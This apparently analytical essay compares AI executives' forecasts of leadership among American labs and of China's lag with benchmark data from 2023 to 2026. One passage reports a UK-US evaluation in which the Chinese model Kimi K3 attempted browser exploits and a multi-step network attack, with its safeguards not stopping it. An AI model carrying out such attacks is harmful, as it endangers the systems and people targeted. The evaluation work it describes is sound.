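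LeCun was wrong to suggest that OpenAI wasn't particularly ahead of other labs. Like Google's managers, he was judging OpenAI by a model that was already out of date. LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023, scored 63% on MMLU, and Meta had no model to match GPT-4's 86% until July 2024. He therefore underestimated OpenAI's lead over Meta by more than a year, although nobody outside OpenAI and its partners could easily have known that in January.

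LeCun also said little about OpenAI's product lead, which mattered more at the time, since a product can change competitors' business even if its technology isn't new to them. Meta seems to have understood this, and LeCun's opinion didn't keep it from reacting. In late February, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new group to work on generative AI.

### "We Have No Moat"

In early April 2023 a Google engineer, Luke Sernau, wrote an internal memo arguing that Google and OpenAI had focused on competing with each other while people working on open models had been "quietly eating our lunch". The research firm SemiAnalysis published the leaked memo on 4 May under the title *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*, where a "moat" is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy.

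Sernau was impressed by the progress since LLaMA's parameters leaked online in early March. Within weeks, hobbyists and students had got it running on laptops and phones and found ways to adapt it in an evening on a single computer. He thought they were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He expected that people wouldn't pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good, and he advised Google to publish more of its own models and lead the open community instead of competing with it.

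One of his main examples was Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that a group led by Berkeley researchers had trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Using GPT-4 to grade the answers, the group found that Vicuna reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. But another Berkeley team showed later in May that models trained this way mostly learned to sound like ChatGPT. Human raters liked their answers, but the models had gained little in factual accuracy. The $100 also left out what Meta had spent on training LLaMA, which the hobbyists needed as a starting point.

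Sernau was right that open-weight models would gain on closed ones, but he overestimated how far they would get. On the Arena, the best closed model's expected share of wins against the best open-weight one fell from 73% in May 2023 to about 57% in March 2026. But open-weight models still hadn't overtaken closed ones, and they were months behind on the ECI that spring.

He was also wrong that customers wouldn't pay for closed models. Open-weight models are cheap and did become good enough for many purposes, but OpenAI and Anthropic have built large businesses on closed ones. The hobbyists' low costs also didn't extend to the best models, which kept getting more expensive to train.

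The memo had little visible effect on either company. Hassabis said in a July 2023 interview that it was genuine but that he disagreed with its conclusions. In February 2024 Google released Gemma, a family of small open-weight models, which was close to what Sernau had recommended, but it kept its best Gemini models closed.

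## Claims of a lasting lead among American companies, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, a month after Sernau's leaked memo argued that OpenAI had no moat, Altman seemed to claim the opposite at an Economic Times event in India. The investor Rajan Anandan, who had once run Google's business in India, asked him how a small team with $10 million could build something substantial in AI. Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", the large general models on which other products are built. He also said it was a start-up's job to try anyway.

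Altman's answer spread without the question he had been asked. When the head of the Indian company Tech Mahindra publicly took up the challenge, Altman replied that people had taken the remark out of context and that "the question was about competing with us with $10 million", according to CoinGape. *‘Not possible to build AI with $10 mn’* (Mathew, 2025) reports that the clip resurfaced in January 2025, after DeepSeek put the cost of one final training run at less than $6 million. That figure excluded staff, earlier experiments and chip purchases.

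Altman's judgment was about companies with a total budget of $10 million, and it looks right, because no company is known to have reached the frontier on that budget. As a claim about competitors in general, it would have been wrong within nine months. Altman spoke about three months into GPT-4's lead on the ECI, which lasted 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. It is the longest lead Epoch AI has found. Storyboard18 reports that when Altman was back in India in February 2025, he said he had been talking about "a very specific time" and still thought it was expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models.

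### Forecasts of first place

Mark Zuckerberg went further and predicted that Meta would overtake everyone. "We’re investing massively to build the leading AI," he said in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In July, when Meta released Llama 3.1, he said the company expected "future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry", according to Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg wants Meta's newest AI model to become the industry standard*. In an open letter that day, he predicted that this would happen starting in 2025.

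Meta was close to the lead at the time. Its largest Llama 3.1 model scores 129 on the ECI, one point below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the leader. That November, Fortune (2024) also judged that Llama had mostly caught up with its closed rivals.

But the best models then began improving faster. Epoch AI has estimated the earlier pace at 8 points a year in one analysis and 6 in another. At those rates, the best model of April 2025 would have scored about 135 or 136, only slightly more than the 133 scored by Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released that month. The actual leader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 145. Zuckerberg's forecast therefore failed mainly because he underestimated how fast his rivals would improve. Much of their improvement came from reasoning models, and OpenAI had released its first ones seven months before Llama 4.

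In July 2024, as xAI began training on 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, Musk posted that the cluster would help the company train "the world's most powerful AI by every metric by December this year". Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and scored 139, against 143 for OpenAI's o1. In July 2025 Musk called Grok 4 the smartest AI in the world. Grok 4 was about level with OpenAI's o3, but OpenAI had already released a stronger version, o3-pro.

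xAI's hardware had given Musk good reason for confidence. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, thought xAI might overtake Google in its ability to train large models, though it wondered whether scale still mattered as much. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, xAI used about seven and a half times as much training compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 3 points higher. Musk had expected Google's resources to decide the race in 2018, and he made much the same mistake about his own.

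In December 2024, Nadella said on the BG2 podcast that Microsoft and OpenAI had had "two years of runway — pretty much uncontested", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella claims OpenAI had two years of runway*. He doubted that anyone would have a two-year lead again. The Decoder reports that he credited the partnership with attracting cloud customers such as Shopify, Stripe and Spotify, which had used Amazon's or Google's services.

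If Nadella meant models, two years overstated the lead. Even counting from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, its lead lasted about 18 months, and Anthropic was in front again for 84 days in the summer of 2024. Two years better describes the product lead, because no other chatbot came near ChatGPT's popularity in that time. Pichai had objected on different grounds a week earlier, offering to compare Google's models with Microsoft's own "any day, any time" and pointing out that Microsoft was using someone else's.

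Nadella's forecast has held up so far. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took first place on the ECI, and the median one kept it for about seven weeks. A company can lead for longer by replacing its own best model, as OpenAI did with o1-mini and o1, which together kept it in first place for 194 days, until 25 March 2025.

Altman had lowered his expectations by then. He wrote on Reddit on 31 January 2025, in answer to a question about DeepSeek, that OpenAI would produce better models but "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". He was right that the lead would shrink but perhaps a little optimistic that OpenAI would keep it, since Google took first place less than two months later.

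### How far behind each company was

The table below shows each lag as of the model's release date, calculated with the strict look-up method from the May and June 2026 editions of Epoch AI's scores. It gives a range where the data leave the date uncertain or the two editions disagree.

| Model | Released | ECI score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129 | 1–2 |
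| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | January 2025 | 136 | 4 |
| xAI's Grok 3 | February 2025 | 139 | 2 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142 | 2 |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133 | 7 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147 | 1–3 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 4 |
| Meta's Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155 | 2–4 |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 149 | 8 |
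| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161 | 1.5 |

These figures understate how far behind the followers usually were, because a company's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model and grows until its next release. For a year, Meta had no model in the data better than Maverick, so by early April 2026 it was almost 19 months behind. OpenAI isn't in the table because it usually led. According to the June 2026 scores, it had lost first place only twice since September 2024, both times to Google and each time for about three weeks.

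The Arena ranked the companies differently. In March 2026, xAI was second with a rating of 1,495, Google was third with 1,494, and OpenAI was fourth with 1,481 (Stanford HAI, 2026). An xAI executive could have used that ranking to claim near-parity with Anthropic, a month before Grok 4.3 Beta placed eight months behind on the ECI.

By November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI shared the lead. Their newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the ECI (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026), and *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says they were level. Fable ranked first on a separate index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released the same week, was one point behind Astra and four behind Fable on that index, according to Mowshowitz.

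The order changes again with the type of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked Astra first on a test covering fields such as chip design, law and biology, but found it bad at software engineering. The paper described Neon as impressively improved but still overrated. A leader who said in November 2026 that their company was "ahead" of one of the other two could probably have found a benchmark to support the claim.

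### Meta's year of catching up

On 24 January 2025, four days after DeepSeek released R1, Zuckerberg posted that he expected Llama 4 to become the leading model that year. He also announced $60 billion to $65 billion in capital spending. Two days later The Information reported that Meta had set up four "war rooms" to study how DeepSeek had made its models so cheaply. According to the report, some of Meta's AI managers feared that the next Llama would be worse than DeepSeek's model.

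Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 and advertised an Arena rating of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it second on the leaderboard. But the rated version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and people couldn't download it. Arena's organizers said Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". When they added the public version, it ranked 32nd.

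Some people also accused Meta of training the models on benchmark questions, which it denied. Yann LeCun told the *Financial Times* in January 2026, as he was leaving Meta, that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said Zuckerberg had then lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun had disagreed with Meta's new AI leadership, so he wasn't a neutral source, but the Arena episode supports his claim that the team used different models.

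Meta's huge spending on computing hadn't gone into these models. Epoch AI estimates that Maverick took 2.2 × 10^24 operations to train, about a seventeenth as many as the largest Llama 3.1. Meta had meant a much bigger model, Behemoth, to compete for first place, but postponed it in May and never released it.

In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run the new Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg personally recruited researchers from competitors. Altman said on a podcast that month that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, that "none of our best people" had accepted, and that he didn't think Meta was great at innovation. By the end of June, at least seven OpenAI researchers had left for Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, one of ChatGPT's creators. Mark Chen, OpenAI's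 chief research officer, told his staff it felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something.

Altman therefore underestimated Meta as a recruiter, and perhaps also as a developer. In a memo of 30 June, Zuckerberg told employees that Meta would start work on new models "to get to the frontier in the next year or so". The first, Muse Spark, came out nine months later and was two to four months behind the frontier. By September 2026, an updated version scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on a coding index and three points below the leader, Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

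The recovery changed Meta's position on open models. The company kept Muse Spark closed, then returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. In an essay quoted by Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg wrote that the goal should be for American open-source models "to be the best globally". This was a narrower goal than in 2024, when he expected Llama to beat closed models too.

Zuckerberg was right by the time of Meta's hiring drive that the company was far behind, so the drive didn't result from a misjudgment. His earlier optimism could have done more harm. If he had expected reasoning models to improve so quickly, Meta might have started its own sooner and spent less on catching up. But no public document shows that anyone at Meta delayed work on reasoning models because they thought OpenAI's were unimportant, so this is a guess.

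### The second "code red"

Altman's "code red" memo of December 2025 also responded to a real change. Google led OpenAI by 3 points on the ECI, equal to nearly three months of progress at the recent pace. By the look-up method, however, OpenAI had been behind for only 13 days when Altman sent the memo.

According to news reports of the memo, he was putting off advertising in ChatGPT, AI agents for shopping and health, and Pulse, a feature that writes each user a daily briefing. He wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and better at personalizing its answers, and to refuse fewer harmless questions. He moved employees between teams and scheduled a daily call for those in charge of the work. It made sense that most of these improvements concerned the product, since having a slightly less capable model would matter to OpenAI mainly if it led people to switch to Gemini.

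OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo. The Verge had reported that OpenAI first planned the release for later in the month. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the code red had directed more resources to ChatGPT but wasn't the reason for releasing the model that week. OpenAI couldn't have built a new frontier model in ten days, so the memo could have affected only the final work on the model and its release date.

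Altman had promised a model that would beat Gemini 3. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.2 slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.7 to 153.5, but the difference is far smaller than the margin of error.

Altman seems to have judged Gemini 3 correctly as a model but overestimated its effect on customers. On the day GPT-5.2 came out, he told CNBC that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared, and that he expected to end the code red by January. The code red had hardly had time to reduce the effect, so he had probably overestimated Google's short-term threat to ChatGPT. The mistake cost OpenAI at most a few months of advertising revenue, since it began testing advertisements in February 2026.

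Anthropic's best model was also behind Gemini 3 Pro, but the company had fewer consumers to lose than OpenAI and didn't react in the same way. Two days after Altman's memo, Amodei said at a conference that Anthropic had less need for code reds because it sold mainly to businesses.

### Spending to avoid falling behind

Executives often explain their spending on data centres by arguing that spending too little is riskier than spending too much. On an earnings call in July 2024, Pichai said "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". On a podcast in September 2025, Zuckerberg said it would be "very unfortunate" if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but he thought the risk of building too slowly was higher.

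Both companies acted on this by raising their capital spending. Alphabet's rose from $32 billion in 2023 to $53 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025, and Meta's from $28 billion to $39 billion and then $72 billion. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release. In a late 2025 interview with Nadella, the Dwarkesh Podcast put the total for 2026 at $500 billion.

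Pichai said that if Google built too much, it could use the equipment for its other services, an argument that didn't depend on what his competitors were doing. Google also rents computing to other companies, so it could hope to rent out spare machines.

Zuckerberg was thinking more about rivals. In a Bloomberg interview in July 2024, he said that many companies might be overbuilding, but that a company that fell behind would be "out of position" for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. In terms of the race models, he believed the race was highly decisive. Meta had no cloud business that could rent out spare capacity, although it could use better AI to choose posts and advertisements.

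Two Microsoft executives placed less value on a small lead. In a February 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, which has a chapter called "AI won't be winner-take-all", Nadella predicted that the industry would build too much computing capacity and looked forward to renting some of the excess. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's consumer AI, said two months later that it was cheaper to build models three to six months behind the frontier. Microsoft still spent enormous sums, which suggests that a company could justify such spending without believing in a winner-take-all race. In March 2025, Nadella explained the spending by pointing to demand: "The world will need more compute" (quoted in Madrona's *Inside Microsoft’s AI Bet*).

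The evidence on demand mostly supports him. Epoch AI found in 2026 that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, seemed to be growing much faster than supply. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Much of the spending went to serving customers, whom Anthropic would have had even if OpenAI's models had been worse.

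Amodei has described deciding how many data centres to order as a forecasting problem, because a company has to order them a year or two before it knows its revenue. If it orders too few, it can't serve its customers, and if it orders too many, it could go bankrupt. He accused some unnamed competitors of taking too much risk.

Demand and competition are hard to separate, because customers whom one company can't serve will go to another. The evidence of a rival's influence is stronger where a company paid for speed. Meta's $14.3 billion purchase is the best example, since Zuckerberg would have had little reason to pay so much for Wang and a minority stake if Llama 4 had been level with its competitors. A more accurate estimate of rivals' progress would probably have made little difference to most of the data centres. Alphabet and Microsoft expected to sell the capacity anyway, and misjudging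 a competitor's model by a few months matters little when the buildings take years to finish.

### Sales talk and private opinion

Perhaps the executives never believed their own forecasts and were only trying to impress investors and recruits. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) calls Altman "the seller" and, drawing on a book by Kevin Roose, repeats former colleagues' complaint that he tells different people different things. Some of those colleagues now compete with him, which may bias their accounts.

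Private documents support the suspicion in some cases. When Zuckerberg publicly predicted that Llama 4 would lead, some of his managers were already worried that it would lose to DeepSeek. It isn't clear that they had told him, so he may have been badly informed rather than insincere. Five months later, he predicted in a memo to employees that Meta would reach the frontier in about a year, which was much closer to the truth than his public forecasts. He was still trying to motivate new staff, but they knew how far behind Meta was and would have noticed if he had exaggerated.

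Altman was also more cautious in private. In a memo written before Gemini 3 came out, which The Information reported in November 2025, he warned employees that Google's progress could create "temporary economic headwinds" for OpenAI and that he expected the mood outside the company to be rough for a while. But he told them OpenAI was catching up fast, so the memo was partly meant to keep up morale. In public, he briefly congratulated Google on Gemini 3 and said it looked like a great model.

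Whether a company's model leads can depend on the measure. OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "the world’s most intelligent and aligned". Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it came first on the ECI, with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Artificial Analysis put it five points behind the same Claude model. OpenAI's staff may have believed the claim, but they had also chosen which benchmarks appeared in the announcement.

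## Estimates of how far China is behind the United States, 2017 to 2026

People have disagreed far more about China's position in AI than about the order of the American companies. Eric Schmidt has changed his mind twice. In November 2017, as executive chairman of Google's parent company, he told a conference in Washington that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and be better by 2025. In May 2024 he said the US was two or three years ahead, which he called "an eternity" in his field. That December he said China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months.

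Schmidt was probably too worried in 2017 and too relaxed in May 2024. Epoch AI, using data through December 2025, found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

### Nine years of claims

The table compares claims from 2023 and 2024 with that 14-month maximum. For later claims, it gives the lag on the day each was made, calculated from Epoch AI's scores with the strict look-up method. That method can produce slightly shorter lags than Epoch AI's own count.

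| Date | Speaker | Interest | Claim about China | Measured lag | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Eric Schmidt, Alphabet | Wanted a national AI strategy | Level by 2020, ahead by 2025 | No index for 2020; still behind in 2025 | Overestimate |
| March 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | Wanted more federal spending | Could lead within a decade on current trends | Deadline is 2031 | Can't be scored yet |
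| October 2021 | Nicolas Chaillan, formerly US Air Force | Had just resigned in protest | The contest is "already over" | Still behind in 2025 | Overestimate |
| June 2023 | Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, researchers | Favoured regulating AI | Two to three years behind | At most 14 months | Underestimate by 10 months or more |
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai, Alibaba | Needed American chips | About two years behind | At most 14 months | Underestimate by 10 months or more |
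| May 2024 | Eric Schmidt | Invested in AI and defence | Two to three years behind | At most 14 months | Underestimate by 10 months or more |
| July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Needed American chips | One to two years behind | At most 14 months | Underestimate, unless he meant the lower end |
| January 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Competitor; wanted export controls | DeepSeek-V3 is close to US models 7–10 months older | No score for the original V3 | Can't be scored |
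| June 2025 | David Sacks, White House | Promoted exports of American AI | Three to six months behind | About 6 months | None |
| September 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Wanted to sell chips to China | "Nanoseconds" behind | 5 months | Overestimate by 5 months |
| November 2025 | Jensen Huang | As above | "Going to win" | No deadline | Can't be scored |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Competitor | About six months behind | 9 months | Overestimate by 3 months |
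| January 2026 | Arthur Mensch, Mistral | Sells open-weight models | That China is behind is a "fairy tale" | 9 months | Overestimate by 9 months |

Before ChatGPT, the best-known errors overestimated China. Outsiders could see China's research papers, patents and 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but these mostly showed resources and ambition. The National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired, asked Congress to raise spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year. Its forecast was conditional, and the US has since changed course by restricting China's access to chips. Chaillan, who had been the Air Force's first chief software officer, blamed what he considered America's defeat partly on long debates about AI ethics.

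After ChatGPT's release, the errors ran in the opposite direction, overstating the US lead. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reports that some experts thought in late 2022 that the US was at least three years ahead. The estimate by Toner, Xiao and Ding is the hardest of the later ones to check, since outsiders could test few Chinese chatbots in June 2023. Baidu didn't open its Ernie Bot to the public until that August. Toner, Xiao and Ding may also have been estimating how long China would need to match GPT-4, but Chinese developers did that in less than two years too.

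Since 2025 most estimates have been within a few months of the measured lag, probably because anyone can now download a Chinese model and test it. Huang and Mensch are the exceptions. Huang probably did not mean "nanoseconds" literally, and within hours of his November remark he issued a statement urging America to win by "racing ahead". But in April he had told a Washington audience that China was "right behind us", and each of these statements supported his case for selling chips to China.

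Chinese developers have often been gloomier than foreigners about China's position. Liang said in 2024 that the real gap was between originality and imitation. He estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing power to get the same results, because their training methods and their data were each about half as efficient. At a meeting in Beijing in January 2026, Alibaba's Justin Lin gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said at the same meeting that the gap "may be widening", Egypt Independent reports.

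Tang was right. In July 2025 Alibaba released a Qwen model that scored 145.3 on the ECI, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed three months earlier. No Chinese model in the data had done noticeably better by the time Tang spoke, so the lag had grown from three months to nine. He made the remark two days after Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong, when a founder would normally want to sound confident. But talk of a widening gap could also help Chinese companies ask their government for support.

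### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1. Unlike o1, R1 was free for anyone to download, and DeepSeek published a paper on how it had trained the model by reinforcement learning. Few people in the West had heard of the company six months earlier, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (CSIS, 2025). By 27 January its app had passed ChatGPT in the iPhone App Store rankings. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, erasing about $590 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) puts the total loss for American technology stocks at $1 trillion.

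Investors were most frightened by the $5.576 million cost that DeepSeek had published a month earlier for V3, the model from which it made R1. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure excluded staff, chip purchases, earlier experiments and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, though DeepSeek later put the cost of that training at only $294,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent more than $500 million on chips over its history.

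Amodei argued in an essay nine days after R1's release that even the real saving on V3 was ordinary. He said the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He thought V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet, so he halved the expected cost again. Training V3 for an eighth of what American companies had paid a year earlier would therefore have been "on trend". He had every reason to play down a cheap competitor, but he also said that his own company had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Sonnet, which would mean V3 had cost perhaps a fifth or a tenth as much, not a hundredth.

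Investors seem to have concluded that companies would need fewer chips if they could train good models so cheaply. But Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft kept raising their spending on data centres, and Nvidia's shares had recovered by the summer. In January 2026 Hassabis called the West's response to R1 a "massive overreaction". His description fits the market's reaction well, although he runs one of the companies that R1 had embarrassed.

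R1's capability was real, however. It was one to four months behind by the ECI, depending on how one counts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) uses a different index and finds that R1 came out 130 days after the first closed model of equal capability. By either measure, R1 was about as close as any Chinese developer got to the frontier before 2026. People who had believed Schmidt's estimate of two or three years had good reason to be surprised.

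### What the government testers found

R1 was one reason the US government began evaluating Chinese models. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate Chinese frontier models. Two months later, CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models and found that they lagged behind the best American ones. In November it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

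The third evaluation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and put it level with GPT-5, about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested that the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, about two months behind.

CAISI scores models by much the same method as Epoch AI, but on a different scale. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times DeepSeek V4's.

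CAISI belongs to the department that runs America's export controls, so people might suspect it of making China look weak. But it committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. It also ran V4 on its own rented machines with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up. Its results on security skills roughly agree with British ones. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. That would put it five to eight months behind on those skills.

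DeepSeek's figure was misleading mainly because of the tests DeepSeek chose. The next table compares Chinese models with the best American result on the same test. The first six rows come from CAISI's evaluation of V4, the next two from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the last from a joint British and American study described below.

| Task | Best US result | Chinese result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
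| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 96% | 90% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Repairing public code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Moving programs to another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Security challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Expert exam questions (HLE-Diamond) | 68% | 37% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
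| Scientific research tasks (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 63% | 34% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Writing attacks on browser software (ExploitBench) | 76%, average of top models | 32% (Kimi K3) |

Chinese models nearly match American ones on mathematics and well-known public tests, but are far behind on most other tests. Tuning to public tests explains part of this, but can't explain all of it, since ExploitBench is public and has one of the widest gaps in the table. The kind of work also matters, since many of the tests with large gaps require a long series of steps, where an early mistake can ruin the result. There are exceptions, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67%, the highest of any model.

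### Closing or widening?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, eleven weeks after CAISI estimated that China was eight months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a 6 to 12 month lead, and that this lead might have collapsed. Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) quoted analysts who thought the gap could shrink to weeks. Chow wrote that it seemed to have already shrunk that far.

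The claim that China was only "weeks" behind rested largely on Arena rankings. Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June, in Arena's comparisons of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text. But "weeks" was accurate only for the kinds of work Kimi did best. On the ECI, it lagged by 4.4 months, an improvement on the nine-month lag in January.

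A week later, the joint study *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi never gained full control of the target in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models gained full control 20 times on average. The testers also had Kimi attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to between 28 and 29. Shen reported the results under a headline that put Kimi "well behind". However, the study was preliminary, and its overall estimate of Kimi's skill came from ExploitBench alone. Kimi also completed the whole network attack once in ten tries, which only four publicly released models had done before, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting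 the attack.

So within eight days, newspapers could truthfully report both that a Chinese model had caught up with American ones and that it was far behind them. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, drew on both kinds of evidence in the council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). He called Kimi K3 probably the best Chinese model and the best open-weight one, but contrasted Moonshot's claim that the model was comparable to Claude Fable with the joint assessment.

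Reports of a trend are even harder to reconcile, partly because some use points and others use months. The Decoder took CAISI's May evaluation as evidence that the gap kept widening, while CAISI itself described an American lead that "tends" to be roughly eight months. Both can be right, because a constant lag in months becomes a larger gap in points when progress speeds up. If the frontier gains 6 points a year on the ECI, a seven-month lag equals 3.5 points. At the more recent pace of 14 points a year, it equals about 8.

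Some estimates, like Stanford's 2.7% for the Arena, are percentages, which can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the scores rise. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state newspaper *China Daily*, gave around 3%. Reports can also attach a percentage to the wrong model. A *Fortune* article in September applied Stanford's 2.7% to DeepSeek, but the Chinese model in that comparison was Dola-Seed. By Stanford HAI's figures, DeepSeek's best model was about twice as far behind.

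Changing the test can change the measured gap overnight. On 27 October Artificial Analysis replaced its Intelligence Index with a version in which private questions or hidden answers make up 60% of the score. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), an essay in Chinese by an AI entrepreneur, notes that a Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was twelfth on the new one, with 47 points to 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, and no Chinese model was in the top ten. 祁 thinks the new version is fairer because it tests long, difficult work instead of knowledge.

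However, China is much closer on another Artificial Analysis measure, the Progress Index, which is designed for comparing models over several years. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because time had passed. The same effect explains some of the swings in the rankings. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says Kimi K3 fell from third place in July to ninth by September as American companies released new models.

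The evidence best supports a Chinese lag of about three to five months on broad indexes in the second half of 2026, and a longer lag on private tests and long tasks. On the broad indexes, the lag had clearly shrunk since January. The gap in security skills also narrowed, as UK AISI found open-weight models four to seven months behind in 2026, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The evidence that the gap has widened again since October is weaker, because much of it comes from the change of index. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

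A business choosing a model may care more about price than about how far China is behind. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 cost less than the most comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports a similar conclusion from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind and drastically cheaper. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites the co-founder of a firm that tracks companies' use of AI, who says Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost. An executive who needs only those tasks done could fairly say that China had caught up, but an official worried about cyberattacks would care more about the other 25%.

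### The same estimate, opposite policies

The US first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough and that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". On that reasoning, somebody could support the controls whether they thought China was one year behind or three, so a better estimate probably wouldn't have changed the decision.

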